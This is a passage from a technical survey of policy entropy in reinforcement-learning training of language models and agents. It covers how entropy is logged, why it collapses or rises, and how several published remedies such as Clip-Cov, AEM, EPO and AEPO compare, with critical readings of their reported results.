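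TRL's GRPO trainer, including in its 2025 versions, logs the mean entropy over tokens regardless of which loss the user selects. It averages on each processor first, so the number of processors can affect the result. OpenRLHF also logs a mean over tokens, regardless of the policy loss. A GRPO run in TRL and one in verl can therefore report different entropies for identical rollouts.

The problem is older than language-model training. In earlier versions of RLlib, a general reinforcement-learning library, one algorithm reported entropy summed over the batch while another reported the mean. For a batch of 4,000 actions at 0.5 nats each, the first would log 2,000 and the second 0.5. Doubling the batch size would double only the sum.

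Running a small batch with known entropies through the logging code, such as the two-trajectory example, reveals the rule within minutes. Besides the length figures recommended for comparing two policies, anyone publishing an entropy curve should record:

- the aggregation rule, the library version, and whether the software averaged across processors
- the sampling temperature and any truncation, and whether the entropies include them
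- the coefficient and aggregation rule of every entropy or KL term, and whether each is in the loss or the reward
- the summed entropy and token count of each trajectory, from which a reader can recalculate the curve under any of the four rules

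## When entropy falls during training

Policy entropy usually falls early in reward training, even when the objective contains no entropy term. Part of this fall comes from learning, because a policy that has found a good answer should give it more probability. The fall becomes harmful when the policy stops producing alternatives it still needs.

### How rewards concentrate probability

Consider a position where four tokens have probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, so the entropy is 0.94 nats. If an update raises the likely token's logit by 0.1, its probability rises to 0.721 and the entropy falls by 0.041 nats. If the update raises the logit of an unlikely token by the same amount instead, that token's probability rises to 0.109 and the entropy increases by 0.014 nats. Cui and colleagues give the general rule for a small update:

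change in entropy ≈ −Cov(ln p, change in logit)

The covariance is taken over the possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities. It is positive when the logits of likely tokens rise more than those of unlikely ones.

Rewards enter through the logit changes. Under a natural policy gradient, which measures the size of a step by how far the distribution moves, each logit changes by the learning rate η times the action's advantage. The rule becomes:

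change in entropy ≈ −η Cov(ln p, advantage)

An ordinary policy gradient also multiplies each advantage by the action's probability. In both cases, entropy tends to fall when likely actions are better than unlikely ones, as is usual for a pretrained model on problems it can partly solve. The derivation assumes that each context's logits can change independently. In a real network, all contexts share weights, so an update in one context also changes the distributions in others.

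Cui and colleagues checked the rule by training Qwen2.5-7B with one GRPO update per batch, treating each whole response as a single action. The covariance stayed positive throughout, and its curve had much the same shape as that of the rate of entropy decline. The covariance was smaller on harder prompts, where likely responses are less reliably good. They write in their abstract that the two quantities "matched exactly", but they divided log-probabilities by response length in the experiment, so the results support a match only in shape, not in size.

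### The drift from one sampled response

Zhao and colleagues derive a version for agents, in which the action is a complete turn. A sampled response changes the entropy at a rate, or drift, of

drift = advantage × (surprisal − response entropy)

A policy that assigns probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 to four complete responses illustrates all four sign cases. A natural-gradient step of size 0.01 with an advantage of +1 moves 1% of every response's probability to the sampled one. An advantage of −1 does the reverse.

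| Sampled response | Advantage | Surprisal − entropy | Drift | Its probability after the step | Change in entropy (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Likely (0.7) | +1 | −0.584 | −0.584 | 0.703 | −0.0059 |
| Unlikely (0.1) | +1 | +1.362 | +1.362 | 0.109 | +0.0132 |
| Likely (0.7) | −1 | −0.584 | +0.584 | 0.697 | +0.0058 |
| Unlikely (0.1) | −1 | +1.362 | −1.362 | 0.091 | −0.0141 |

Entropy falls when training reinforces a likely response or discourages an unlikely one. If every response had an advantage of +1, the effects on entropy would cancel on average, because the policy draws the likely response more often but each unlikely response has a larger effect: 0.7 × (−0.584) + 0.3 × 1.362 = 0.

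Entropy therefore falls on net only if the rewards favour likely responses. Suppose the likely response is right and the others are wrong. With the average reward of 0.7 as the baseline, the advantages are +0.3 for the right response and −0.7 for the others, and the average drift is −0.409. If only one of the unlikely responses is right, the average drift is +0.136, so entropy rises at first and falls once that response has become dominant. The average drift equals −Cov(ln p, advantage), in agreement with Cui and colleagues. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026), which studies agent training, derives the same kind of covariance relation for whole responses.

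For a whole episode, the theorem assumes that how often the agent reaches each situation does not change. It therefore leaves out the effect seen in the earlier search agent, whose total entropy rose as it searched more because it chose queries more often.

Zhao and colleagues tested the sign rule on WebShop with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They used an approximate form of the rule to predict which responses would lower entropy. When they left those responses out for the first 50 training steps, entropy rose. When they left out the opposite set, it fell.

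### Which updates cause the collapse

*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* attributes collapse mainly to tokens with positive advantages. In its experiments on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, ordinary GRPO with four updates per batch had an entropy of 0.018 nats. Training only on tokens with zero or positive advantages gave 0.015, while training only on tokens with zero or negative advantages gave 0.884. Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, found the same contrast between training on right answers alone and on wrong answers alone. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, such as checked mathematics answers.)

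Both papers explain the contrast by noting that samples consist mostly of likely tokens, so positive advantages mostly make likely tokens likelier. That explanation is incomplete, because unlikely tokens are sampled less often but each has a larger effect, which offsets the effect of the likely ones. Subtracting a constant from every reward doesn't change the average update on fresh rollouts, as in the derivation behind Dr. GRPO. So for any one prompt, rewarding right answers pushes the policy in the same average direction as penalising wrong ones, and both should move entropy the same way, at least at first.

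Clipping is a likely reason they don't. When training reuses a batch for several updates, unlikely tokens reach the limits on the probability ratio first. The upper limit stops the probabilities of unlikely tokens in right answers from rising further, which removes updates that would raise entropy. Updates that would lower entropy are removed by the lower limit, which stops the probabilities of unlikely tokens in wrong answers from falling further. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, derive these two effects and confirm them in experiments. Only the first effect applies when training on right answers alone, and only the second when training on wrong answers alone.

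Entropy can also collapse without clipping. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* trained the same model with one update per batch, so nothing was clipped. Entropy still dropped from about 0.25 nats to nearly zero, mostly in the first 50 steps.

Du, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UloRL*, attribute the fall in entropy more narrowly to "well-mastered positive tokens", which are tokens that appear in correct answers and already have a probability of at least 0.99 under the model. They trained three Qwen3 models, the largest with 30 billion parameters, on responses of up to 128,000 tokens. Entropy fell gradually in ordinary training and rose when they excluded the well-mastered tokens.

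The token-level theory makes this result surprising. According to the formula of Hao and colleagues, reinforcing a token with probability 0.99, when a single alternative has the remaining 0.01, changes entropy about 270 times less than reinforcing the 0.7 token in the example. Such high-probability tokens are very common, but even if they made up 99% of a response and 0.7 tokens made up the other 1%, the 0.7 tokens would contribute more to the fall. Two things could reconcile the theory with the experiment. Raising confidence at thousands of easy positions may also raise it at other positions, because they share the same weights. The exclusion also applied only to right answers, so training still lowered the probability of such high-probability tokens in wrong answers, which raises entropy.

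The experiment shows that excluding mastered positive tokens is enough to prevent the fall, but it doesn't rule out that other positive tokens contribute to it. *Revisiting Entropy* supports the broader claim with a run that dropped a small random subset of positive tokens, whatever their probability. Entropy in that run was 0.058 nats, about three times that of ordinary GRPO.

### The entropy–performance law

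Cui and colleagues found that accuracy on validation problems followed entropy along a simple curve:

R = −a·e^H + b

Here R is accuracy, H is mean token entropy, and a and b are constants fitted to each model and dataset. The formula implies a ceiling of b − a, reached when entropy is zero. With a = 0.3 and b = 0.75, for example, accuracy would be 25.5% at 0.5 nats, 41.8% at 0.1 nats and 45% at zero. (One summary box in the paper puts b inside the exponential. The version above is the one that gives the stated ceiling, and verl's *Recipe* (2025) for the paper's methods prints it too.)

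They fitted the curve to 11 base models from the Qwen2.5, Mistral, Llama and DeepSeek-Math families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, trained on mathematics or code. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. For the Qwen2.5 models, a curve fitted to the first 36 training steps predicted accuracy over the next 200 with a typical error of 0.9 percentage points on mathematics and 1.2 on code. GRPO and two other algorithms gave the same curve for Qwen2.5-7B. The curve's constants changed smoothly with model size.

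The exponential law relating accuracy to entropy is useful for forecasting a run whose settings stay the same, but it is weaker evidence that the fall in entropy causes the gain in accuracy. Both quantities change quickly at first and then level off, so a smooth curve with two constants could fit them even if neither caused the other. The exponential form also matters little at these values, because below about 0.2 nats e^H is close to 1 + H and the law is nearly a straight line.

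The law holds only for runs without entropy control. Cui and colleagues note that other models and training on data from other policies show different patterns. When they used their own methods to keep entropy high, they saw no relationship between entropy and accuracy. A model can also improve a great deal without its entropy falling close to zero. *Revisiting Entropy* used an adaptive bonus that switched on whenever entropy fell below 0.3657 nats, apparently its level before training. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 20.4% to 45.4%, slightly above the 45.0% of ordinary GRPO, with entropy still at 0.31 nats.

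The relationship between entropy and average accuracy also varies by task. In the same study, the rank correlation was −0.89 on LiveCodeBench, +0.63 on a test of following instructions and +0.09 on MATH-500. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (November 2026) compared training methods on models with three and seven billion parameters and found that the methods' benchmark rankings did not match their order by entropy. One method, GTPO, drove entropy close to zero early in training, yet its seven-billion-parameter model scored 71.0% on MATH-500.

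### Telling a healthy fall from a harmful one

Suppose two policies each average 50% accuracy on 100 problems. The first solves each problem half the time, while the second always solves the same 50 and never solves the others. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k samples is correct. With k = 8, it is 99.6% for the first policy and 50% for the second.

The two policies also differ in how much they can still learn, because a policy learns from a GRPO group only if the rewards in that group differ. Rewards differ in 99.2% of the first policy's groups and in none of the second's, so the second policy has stopped learning with half the problems unsolved. Its entropy can still be above zero, because the wording of its right and wrong answers can vary.

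These curves help to interpret a fall in entropy:

| Curve | Healthy fall | Harmful fall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success on held-out tasks | Rising | Flat, even if the training reward is rising |
| pass@k for a large k | Steady or rising | Flat or falling |
| Groups with mixed rewards | Fewer, because more groups are all right | Fewer, while many groups are still all wrong |
| Distinct methods among right answers | Several | One, with nearly identical wording |
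| Response length and share of answers in the right format | Stable | Length at the limit, or format failures increasing |

Some training software discards groups whose rewards are all equal, so the share of groups with mixed rewards has to be calculated before this filter is applied. Comparing final answers is also not enough to count distinct methods, because all correct solutions to a mathematics problem reach the same answer.

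An experiment in *Revisiting Entropy* shows why pass@k belongs on this list. It changed only how many updates the optimiser made on each batch:

| Updates per batch | Entropy (nats) | Average accuracy, mathematics | pass@64, mathematics | pass@64, coding and instructions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | not given | 20.4% | 68.4% | 55.3% |
| 1 | 0.118 | 44.1% | 74.4% | 53.2% |
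| 2 | 0.023 | 44.8% | 73.2% | 52.8% |
| 4 | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% | 52.5% |

More updates lowered entropy and slightly raised average accuracy, but the model solved fewer problems within 64 attempts (pass@64). Someone watching only average accuracy would choose four updates. Even with four updates, pass@64 on mathematics was higher than before training, but on the tasks outside mathematics it was lower than before training in every run.

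The same pattern holds across the paper's other runs. The four runs with an entropy below 0.02 nats all had a pass@64 of 71.3% or less on mathematics, and the nine above 0.18 nats all had at least 72.0%. The high-entropy runs had no such advantage outside mathematics, where their pass@64 was 44.3% to 51.8%, compared with 49.5% to 52.5% for the low-entropy runs. Very low entropy was therefore a warning sign for the kind of problem the model trained on, but raising entropy didn't protect its other abilities.

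More entropy doesn't guarantee better coverage even on mathematics. In *On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, GRPO with one update per batch had almost no entropy left, yet it solved 66.5% of AIME 2024 problems within 64 attempts. Raising the upper clipping limit kept more entropy but gave 63.3%, and an entropy bonus gave 54.9%.

### Changing the clipping limits

DAPO counters entropy collapse by raising the upper limit on the probability ratio from 1.2 to 1.28, a change often called "clip-higher". This mainly helps unlikely tokens. During updates on one batch, a token with probability 0.01 in a right answer can rise to 0.012 under the old limit before clipping removes its gradient. Under the new limit, it can rise to 0.0128. A token with probability 0.9 cannot reach either limit, because its ratio cannot exceed 1/0.9, or about 1.11.

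In *Revisiting Entropy*, a small increase in the upper clipping limit raised entropy from 0.018 to 0.539 nats. Loosening the lower limit instead, so that the probability of unlikely tokens in wrong answers could fall further, reduced entropy to 0.016. With the higher upper limit, average accuracy was 44.0%, a point below ordinary GRPO, while pass@64 rose from 71.3% to 73.8%. The method doesn't set a target entropy, so the resulting level varies from run to run. It also has no effect when training makes only one update per batch.

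### Restricting high-covariance tokens

Cui and colleagues intervene on the few tokens that seem to contribute most to the fall. They give each token a score:

score = (ln p − batch mean of ln p) × (advantage − batch mean advantage)

At the first training step of Qwen2.5-7B, the average token score was 0.003, but the top 0.02% of tokens averaged 5.65. Clip-Cov randomly picks tokens that score between 1 and 5, up to 0.02% of the batch, and removes their gradients. KL-Cov penalises the model for moving away from the policy that generated the tokens, but applies the penalty only to the highest-scoring ones (0.2% of the batch for the 7B model and 0.02% for the 32B).

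After GRPO's entropy levelled off, KL-Cov's was more than ten times higher. For the 7B model, average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 38.6% to 40.4% with Clip-Cov and 40.6% with KL-Cov. For the 32B model, it rose from 45.8% to 50.3% with Clip-Cov and 52.2% with KL-Cov. These figures are not the unweighted averages of the seven printed scores. The unweighted averages put Clip-Cov ahead of KL-Cov for the 7B model, so the order of the two methods at that size means little.

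Hao and colleagues' main criticism is that the score compares tokens from different contexts, whereas the theorem compares alternatives within one context. Suppose ln p averages −0.2 across the batch, and a right answer contains a token with probability 0.7 at a position with an entropy of 0.94 nats. The token's ln p of −0.36 is below the batch average, so its score is negative, which suggests that reinforcing it will raise entropy. But the token is the likely one in its own context, so reinforcing it lowers entropy.

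In a test on three models, the score Clip-Cov uses had a rank correlation of only 0.04 to 0.08 with actual changes in entropy. The researchers' own estimate, which uses each position's own entropy, had a correlation of 0.61 to 0.72. Clip-Cov may therefore work for a less specific reason than its derivation suggests. In *Revisiting Entropy*, dropping random positive tokens gave almost the same average accuracy as Clip-Cov (44.9% against 45.0%). Clip-Cov did keep entropy higher, however, and had the best pass@64 of any run, at 75.8%.

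Hao and colleagues argue more generally that existing remedies each adjust only one or two of the four factors that determine the change in entropy: clipping, the advantage, the token's probability and the entropy at its position. For example, some methods give larger advantages to high-entropy tokens to encourage exploration. A larger advantage amplifies the change in entropy, whether that change is a rise or a fall, so these methods can speed up a collapse. Hao and colleagues observed this in training, and in *Revisiting Entropy* a method of this kind also ended with slightly less entropy than GRPO.

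STEER estimates the change in entropy at every token and reduces the weight of tokens with large changes, though never below 0.7 in the main experiments. It treats rises and falls alike, so it slows changes in entropy without aiming for a particular level. On six mathematics benchmarks it averaged 48.6%, against 44.2% for GRPO and 45.7% for Clip-Cov.

### Reweighting successes and failures

*Revisiting Entropy* controls entropy by adjusting the weight of tokens with positive advantages. At each step, the weight falls by 0.05 if entropy is below the target of 0.2 nats and rises by 0.05 otherwise, staying between 0 and 1. Entropy stayed near the target, and average accuracy was 45.7%, the highest of all the runs but only 0.7 points above ordinary GRPO.

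Du and colleagues use a similar switch, excluding mastered positive tokens only while entropy is below a target. This kept entropy stable in all three of their models. Their 30-billion-parameter model improved from 70.9% to 85.1% on AIME 2025, but the full method also included longer outputs, a learned answer checker and cleaner data, so the gain can't be attributed to entropy control alone.

Adaptive Entropy Modulation (AEM), the method of Zhao and colleagues, changes the size of each advantage but not its sign. It averages the token entropies within each turn and rescales these averages to run from 0 to 1 within the group. It then multiplies the advantages of low-entropy turns by more than 1 and those of high-entropy turns by less than 1. In a group of two turns, with the method's strength parameter set to 1, the multipliers would be 1.46 for the low-entropy turn and 0.54 for the high-entropy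 turn.

The effect depends on whether the agent is succeeding. In failed trajectories, the larger multiplier pushes down confident turns harder, which raises entropy. In successful ones it reinforces confident turns, which lowers entropy. Failures are common early in training and successes later, so AEM first holds entropy up and then lets it fall. In the reported runs, GRPO's entropy collapsed at the start and stayed flat, whereas AEM's began higher and ended lower. A low final entropy was therefore compatible with better results:

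| Task and model | Baseline | With AEM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ALFWorld, 1.5B, GRPO | 68.0% | 76.8% |
| ALFWorld, 7B, GRPO | 78.7% | 84.4% |
| ALFWorld, 1.5B, DAPO | 88.5% | 94.5% |
| ALFWorld, 7B, DAPO | 96.1% | 96.6% |
| WebShop, 7B, GRPO | 75.9% | 80.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 32B, DeepSWE | 42.3% | 43.7% |

(DeepSWE is a training recipe for software-engineering agents.)

AEM has a weakness similar to Clip-Cov's. The theorem compares a response's surprisal with the entropy in the same situation, but the method compares average entropies across different situations. A turn can therefore get a low multiplier just because its situation allows many reasonable responses. Zhao and colleagues checked this approximation by sampling 64 responses in each of 64 situations. In 55 of the 64 situations, the multiplier was on the correct side of 1.

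### Balancing the entropy flow

*On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (OPEFO, May 2026) makes one update per batch and separates tokens whose updates are expected to raise entropy from those whose updates are expected to lower it. It then scales the updates in each group so that their estimated effects on entropy cancel. If the estimated increases total 1 and the decreases total 3, it multiplies the first group's updates by 1.5 and the second's by 0.5, so both totals become 1.5.

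Because the two sets of gradients get different multipliers, this does not in general preserve the original direction of optimisation, although the paper says it does. The balance also depends on the size of each estimate. The paper's formula weights a token by (1 − p)², but the formula it is derived from, by Hao and colleagues, gives (1 − p) when there is one update per batch. The rule also resists healthy and harmful falls in entropy alike.

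OPEFO averaged 52.4% on six mathematics benchmarks. GRPO with one update per batch reached 50.1% despite its collapsed entropy, and GRPO with eight updates reached 45.5%. The single-update runs also used a higher learning rate, so the number of updates may not account for the whole 4.6-point gap between the two GRPO results. But the comparison suggests that fresh rollouts and a suitable learning rate can matter more than the choice of method for controlling entropy.

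### Comparing the results

Several of these papers tested the same methods on seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models. The figures are average accuracies on mathematics benchmarks, in percent:

| Method | Cui and colleagues | *Revisiting Entropy* | Hao and colleagues | *On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO, several updates per batch | 38.6 | 45.0 | 44.2 | 45.5 |
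| Higher upper clipping limit | 38.8 | 44.0 | 44.7 | 49.8 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 45.0 | 45.7 | 50.7 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 43.5 | 44.4 | 50.5 |
| The paper's own new method | Clip-Cov and KL-Cov | 45.7 | 48.6 | 52.4 |

The benchmarks and starting models differ between columns, so only comparisons within a column are fair. Within columns, Clip-Cov's advantage over GRPO ranges from zero to 5.2 points, and every paper's own method came first in that paper's tests. *On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* also chose each method's checkpoint by its average score on the same benchmarks it then reported, which tends to inflate the scores. Independent tests of an existing remedy are a better guide than the gain its inventors report, and the gains in those tests are often small.

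A remedy for falling entropy can work early in training and fail later. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, Clip-Cov had the best average accuracy on the three-billion-parameter model, but its run on the seven-billion-parameter model fell from 60.8% on MATH-500 at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000. Responses had grown to the length limit, and the share with an answer in the required format had fallen from 95.2% to 1.0%. Nearly every group then contained only failures, leaving no reward differences to learn from and few high-covariance tokens for Clip-Cov to act on. *What Broke & Why*, Verma's practitioner account, describes a search-agent run in which Clip-Cov led early, but response length later collapsed. It also describes a run without Clip-Cov whose entropy stayed high while its accuracy zigzagged.

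## When entropy rises or stays high

Entropy can rise because the rewards favour unlikely responses, as the drift calculation showed. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also describes this case. Such a rise is useful because the policy is discovering better answers.

Noise can also raise entropy or keep it high. In *Revisiting Entropy Regularization* (2025), an entropy bonus with a coefficient of 0.1 made accuracy drop suddenly and response length increase sharply on both datasets tested. Huang and colleagues tested plain entropy bonuses at different length limits and describe the bonuses' effect as noise rather than structured exploration.

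High entropy can also accompany repetitive reasoning. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) tracked the high-entropy tokens in a DAPO run. At step 20, they included varied words such as "wait" and "perhaps". By steps 80 to 200, they were mostly words such as "so" and "let", which begin the steps of a rigid template. According to the paper, remedies for entropy collapse can cause the opposite problem, entropy explosion.

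### Swings in multi-turn training

*EPO* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with PPO on ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments. An episode can last more than 30 turns, with a single reward of 0 or 1 at the end. Entropy swung sharply during training while the reward barely improved.

The paper calls this a cascade failure and gives two reasons for it. First, the same weights produce every turn, so an update that makes the agent explore more in its early turns also affects its late ones. Second, an unusual early action changes the context of every later turn, and no reward arrives to correct it until the end.

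According to Xu and colleagues' theory, the total deviation in entropy can grow with the square of the number of turns. If entropy drifts by d each turn, the deviation at turn t is td, and the deviations over T turns add up to dT(T + 1)/2. If the deviation were held at d in every turn, the total would be dT. The first total is 5.5 times the second for 10 turns and 10.5 times for 20, which are the figures they give. These figures are calculated for a worst case rather than measured. The swings they plotted occurred between training steps, so a calculation about turns within one episode doesn't directly explain them.

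They gave early turns a larger entropy bonus than late ones to test whether entropy can be controlled separately in different turns. In the introduction, they report almost the same entropy curves as with equal bonuses, in both early and late turns. This conflicts with a later section, where they report that late-turn entropy fell too quickly under the unequal bonuses, which would mean that some separate control is possible.

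*Cyclical Entropy Eruption* also found recurring rises in entropy during agent training. It links them to similarity between the network's internal representations and to interference between gradients.

EPO's remedy combines an ordinary entropy bonus with a penalty on tokens whose entropy is far from its historical average:

penalty = max(0, κₗH̄ − H) + max(0, H − κᵣH̄)

entropy term = λ × (H − αβ × penalty)

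H is the entropy at one token and H̄ is the average entropy over all earlier training steps. The weight β starts at 2 and falls towards 1. The method averages the entropy term over the tokens in each turn, then over turns and trajectories.

The experiments set κₗ to 0 and κᵣ to 2. Entropy is never negative, so the first half of the penalty, which applies to low entropy, is always zero. The second half applies only when entropy exceeds twice the historical average. If that average is 0.5 nats, a token at 1.6 nats has a penalty of 0.6 and a token at 0.01 nats has none. Only the ordinary entropy bonus therefore helps prevent a collapse.

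The ceiling also only weakens the entropy term's reward for uncertainty, which stays positive at every token. Each extra nat above the ceiling still adds λ(1 − αβ), and the paper's performance bound requires αβ to be below 1. The hyperparameter list for ScienceWorld has no entry called α, but it includes an unexplained weight of 0.05. If that is α, the penalty weakens the bonus by at most 10%.

The table shows success rates after convergence, in percent, averaged over three random seeds. The unseen variants are new versions of task types the agent trained on.

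| Task, model and method | Seen variants | With EPO | Unseen variants | With EPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ScienceWorld, 7B, PPO | 38.4 | 96.8 | 39.1 | 96.2 |
| ScienceWorld, 7B, GRPO | 81.6 | 83.8 | 80.9 | 81.3 |
| ALFWorld, 3B, PPO | 72.3 | 73.4 | 70.9 | 74.3 |
| ALFWorld, 3B, GRPO | 63.3 | 75.8 | 63.5 | 75.4 |

The paper's headline gain of 152% comes from the first row. But GRPO reached 81.6% on the same task without EPO, so long episodes with a single final reward don't by themselves make training fail. On ALFWorld, EPO lowered PPO's peak success on seen variants from 95.8% to 85.4%, although average success after convergence rose slightly.

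With the bonus but not the penalty, PPO reached a success rate of only 50–60% on ScienceWorld, compared with 80–100% for the full method. The penalty therefore seems to matter there, which is surprising if it changes the bonus by only 10%. On ALFWorld, PPO without the penalty reached similar final results but learned more slowly.

### Varied reasoning that ignores the task

Entropy can also look healthy while an agent's reasoning stops depending on its task. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, call this template collapse. They write X for everything in the context just before the agent reasons, and Z for the reasoning it then writes. A standard identity splits the entropy of the reasoning into two parts:

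H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z|X)

H(Z) is the entropy of the reasoning when the input is unknown. The conditional entropy H(Z|X) is the average entropy of the reasoning once the input is known. The mutual information I(X;Z) is how much the reasoning reveals about the input that produced it.

Entropy monitoring measures only H(Z|X), the entropy of the policy's output Z given the input X. Each token entropy comes from a distribution conditioned on one context, so by the chain rule the token entropies summed over a trajectory average to H(Z|X). The calculation never compares the policy's outputs for different inputs.

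For example, users might ask a shopping agent for the cheapest kettle half the time and the quietest the other half. In the table, each plan or template counts as a single outcome, and entropies are in nats. The last column is the chance of guessing the request correctly from the reasoning.

| What the agent writes | H(Z\|X) | I(X;Z) | H(Z) | Correct guesses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One of two plans specific to the request | 0.693 | 0.693 | 1.386 | 100% |
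| Half the time a specific plan, half the time one of two shared templates | 1.386 | 0.347 | 1.733 | 75% |
| One of two shared templates | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 | 50% |
| One fixed plan for each request | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 100% |
| One template for both requests | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |

If training moves the agent gradually from the first row to the third, the logged entropy doubles and then returns to its starting value, while the mutual information falls steadily to zero. During the first half, someone watching only entropy might think the agent was exploring more. In the fourth row, by contrast, the entropy is zero but the reasoning still depends fully on the request.

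Wang and colleagues prove a general version of this decline. If a share α of the reasoning comes from a distribution that ignores the input, the mutual information is at most 1 − α times its original value. In the second row, α is one half and the mutual information is exactly half its original value.

#### Estimating the missing term

Nobody can compute I(X;Z) exactly for long texts, so Wang and colleagues use a matching test instead. They take the reasoning samples from a training batch and calculate the probability the model assigns to each one under every prompt in the batch. Retrieval accuracy is the share of samples that are most probable under their own prompt. If the reasoning doesn't depend on the prompt, accuracy falls to chance, which is 1/P for P prompts, or 1.56% for 64.

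```
for each reasoning sample z, written for prompt i:
    for each prompt j in the batch:
        score[j] = log-probability of z given prompt j
    correct if score[i] is the highest
retrieval accuracy = share of samples that are correct
```

According to the paper, the test needs no additional inference pass, but rollouts provide only each sample's score under its own prompt. With 8 prompts and 16 samples each, the test uses 1,024 scores, 896 of which the rollouts don't provide.

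A continuous version takes the log-probability of the reasoning under its own prompt and subtracts the log of its average probability across all prompts. For one sample, the difference can't exceed ln P, where P is the number of prompts, or 2.08 nats for 8 prompts. Dividing the difference by the token count brings back the length problem, because 2.08 nats is 0.010 nats per token over 200 tokens but 0.021 over 100, so shorter reasoning would seem to depend more on the input. Retrieval accuracy and the undivided difference avoid this.

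High retrieval accuracy doesn't prove that the agent used the input well. An agent that copies the customer's request into a fixed template would be easy to match to its prompt. In later turns, the context also contains the agent's own earlier reasoning, so repeating old phrases could make a match easier. The paper's first-turn version of the test avoids this second problem.

#### When each curve moved

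The main experiments trained Qwen2.5-3B for up to 400 steps. Without any intervention, retrieval accuracy fell early, while entropy spiked and stayed high. Task success began to fall only later, so the early drop in retrieval accuracy would have been the useful warning for someone monitoring the run.

Across runs with different training settings, the best version of the mutual-information measure had a rank correlation of +0.39 with task success, while the entropy measures had correlations between −0.11 and −0.14. Mutual information therefore tracked task success more closely, but it still left most of the variation unexplained.

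The paper's own experiments include exceptions. Wang and colleagues compared rules for choosing training prompts in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The table gives peak success and the other two measures at that step.

| Prompts kept for training | Success | Retrieval accuracy | Entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 17% | 0.54 | 2.76 |
| Those with most of the reward variance | 38% | 0.84 | 1.64 |
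| Those with at least a fifth of the largest variance | 45% | 0.36 | 3.01 |
| Selected by response length | 16% | 0.91 | 1.65 |

The most successful run had the highest entropy and the lowest retrieval accuracy, while the least successful run had the highest retrieval accuracy. A fall in retrieval accuracy is a reason to read the agent's reasoning, but it is not enough to show that training has failed.

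#### Why templates take over

Wang and colleagues attribute template collapse to prompts whose rollouts all earn similar rewards. These prompts give little information about which reasoning worked, but the entropy bonus and KL penalty still contribute to the gradient. When they sorted prompts into six groups by reward variance, the task gradient grew with the variance, while the gradient from the two regularisation terms stayed about the same.

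This explains how the entropy bonus could keep reasoning varied without keeping it relevant. The explanation is less convincing for the KL penalty, which pulls the policy towards the original model. That model's reasoning presumably depended on the input, and the paper argues in an appendix that staying close to the model keeps mutual information close to its original value. The paper's extra training curves support this, since stronger KL regularisation kept the mutual-information measures stable.

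A direct test supports the role of reward variance. Training only on the quarter of Sokoban prompts with the most reward variance gave 21.1% success, compared with 11.0% for the quarter with the least. The mutual-information measure was 0.95 in the high-variance run and 0.73 in the low-variance run, while entropy was similar in both, at 2.02 and 1.87.

The proposed remedy ranks prompts by reward variance and keeps the top ones that together account for 90% of the total. With PPO, this raised average peak success on four tasks from 67.6% to 74.5%. But with GRPO on FrozenLake, a game about crossing slippery ice, success fell by 3.0 points.

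Random rewards limit the filtering method, because luck also creates reward variance. As FrozenLake became more random, entropy rose while mutual information and success fell. Filtering helped when up to half of the moves were random, but its advantage disappeared at 80% or more. A less predictable environment can therefore raise entropy without increasing useful exploration.

### Rises after a tool result

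Entropy also rises and falls within a trajectory, for different reasons than it rises over training. In pilot experiments, *Agentic Reinforced Policy Optimization* (ARPO) found that entropy increased in the first 10 to 50 tokens after each tool call. The paper attributes this increase to the difference between external text and the model's own reasoning. Search results raised entropy more than Python output did, which the paper suggests is because search returns informative text, while Python mostly returns definite numbers.

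More frequent tool calls can raise the average entropy even if the agent is no less certain at any point. If the 30 tokens after a tool result average 0.8 nats and all others average 0.2, a 200-token turn has a mean of 0.29 nats. If training shortens the turn to 100 tokens and those averages stay the same, the mean rises to 0.38 nats. Plotting entropy by distance from the last tool result shows whether the rise in entropy after a tool result has grown.

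ARPO uses the jumps to decide where to explore. It generates some complete rollouts, then compares the entropy just after each tool result with the entropy at the start of the trajectory. If the increase is large enough, it branches, sampling several continuations from that point:

branching score = base rate + weight × increase in entropy

The paper describes normalising the increase by summing over tokens and dividing by the vocabulary size. If that is literally correct, an increase of 10 nats with a vocabulary of 152,000 would become less than 0.0001, so the software presumably uses a different scale.

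Branching where entropy is high can concentrate the search on too few trajectories. *Agentic Entropy-Balanced Policy Optimization* (Dong, Bao et al., 2025) found that 56.5% of high-entropy tool turns in ARPO's rollouts were consecutive, with up to six in a row. As a result, 93.4% of branches came from only one to three trajectories in a batch. The training data could therefore consist mostly of variations on one uncertain search.

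Their method, AEPO, multiplies the branching score by 1 − 0.2l, where l is the number of consecutive high-entropy branches so far. After three, the score is 40% of its original value. AEPO also uses entropy to divide the budget between complete rollouts and branches:

complete rollouts = budget × σ(0.2 × (entropy after the question − average entropy after tool results))

Here σ is the logistic function, which equals one half at zero. With a budget of 16, equal entropies give eight complete rollouts and a difference of 1 nat gives 8.8, so the allocation changes little unless the difference is large. In the reported comparison, ARPO typically branched from two or three trajectories, while AEPO could branch from all eight.

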